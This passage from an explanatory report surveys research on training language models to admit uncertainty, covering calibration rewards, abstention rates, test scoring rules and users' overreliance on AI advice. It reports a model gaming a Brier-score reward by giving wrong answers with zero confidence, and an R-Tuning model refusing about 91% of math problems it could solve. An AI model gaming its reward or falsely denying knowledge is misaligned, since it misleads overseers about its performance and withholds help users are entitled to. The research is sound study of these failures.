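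Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. This happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a small model trained on the Brier score alone got almost no medium or hard questions right. With the reward for correctness added, it answered 63% of the medium questions correctly.

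Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model rewarded only for correctness had 63.0% accuracy and a gap of 0.37, the same gap it would have if it always claimed complete certainty. RLCR reduced the gap to 0.03 and accuracy to 62.1%. In mathematics, it reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10.

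A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a product decide which answers to withhold. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time could claim 62% confidence in every answer. The researchers therefore also measured how often a model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. The RLCR model did so about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A product that withheld its answers below a confidence cutoff would still withhold many correct ones.

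A company has less reason to resist this training, because it barely reduces accuracy and lets the company choose the cutoff. But because the company chooses the cutoff, the training may not change what users see.

### Does the gain carry over to new subjects?

The improvement from training usually carries over in part to other kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues trained their model only on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and its errors also fell on three other such sets, for example from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA. On school mathematics problems, a very different subject, errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and correct answers rose slightly.

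An older method, R-Tuning, did much worse on the same mathematics problems. It trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions that the model repeatedly failed. The resulting model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, whereas the original model had solved 83.0%. It had apparently learned to say "I don't know" without learning when to say it, and nearly all its refusals were false denials.

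RLCR also carried over, though imperfectly, to unfamiliar questions. On six sets of them, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21, much smaller than the 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness. But if confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average, using it as a cutoff would still lead to many mistakes. A variant that first learned from written examples was better calibrated after training on mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply.

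*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models on questions about when things happened. Learning from examples made the models better at recognising unanswerable questions on other topics, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident on those topics. Training with rewards therefore does not always work better than training with examples, and the details of the training seem to matter.

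Developers also need models to recognise several kinds of unanswerable question. *TIAR* (2026) modifies the TruthRL reward and tests it on six kinds, including false premises, outdated information and missing details. It reports that the modified reward worked better than the original and narrowed the gap between an 8-billion-parameter model and leading commercial ones.

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact trade-offs between errors and correct answers may not apply to the largest assistants. But Google's Gemini 4 models show that a leading model can have a low guess rate, whatever method Google used.

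### Tests that penalise errors, and published rates

The scoring rule of a public test can decide which training method looks best. On CRAG, a model rewarded only for correctness scores 60.3 and TruthRL scores 56.6 if the test counts only correct answers. If the test also deducts a point for each error, TruthRL leads with 37.2 to the other model's 20.8.

Few tests penalize wrong answers so far. Artificial Analysis does so in its knowledge test, and Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to do the same. Testers can make this change without the companies' permission, so it is easier to achieve than most of the other remedies.

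A scoring penalty has to assume how bad errors and abstentions are, and users differ about both. It is more useful to publish the shares of questions that each model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines, so that users such as a hospital or a quiz writer can apply their own weights. Evaluators could also detect false denials of knowledge by reporting the share of declined questions that the model gets right when told to guess.

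Companies have disclosed such figures selectively. OpenAI published all three shares for two of its models on SimpleQA. Retailers disclose less about searches that return nothing. Sonagara and colleagues report that Target's zero-result rate fell by about half but, following company policy, do not give the actual rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often Target's searches find nothing.

Ordinary users are unlikely to put much pressure on assistants to say "I don't know", because using an assistant can weaken users' sense of what they themselves don't know, leaving them little reason to complain when it guesses. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions chosen so that an AI's advice would be wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated their willingness to say "I don't know", even when they had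 not asked for it. People with access were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet almost twice as confident.

When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people sought and followed the advice less, answered more accurately and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less than people without AI. Business customers already face something like those penalties, as the Air Canada case showed. They can ask a supplier for its model's error and abstention rates before signing a contract, and test the model on their own questions. Consumers cannot easily do either, and the consumer laws described earlier do not specifically require companies to publish such rates, so independent testing is probably the most practical way to put pressure on consumer apps.
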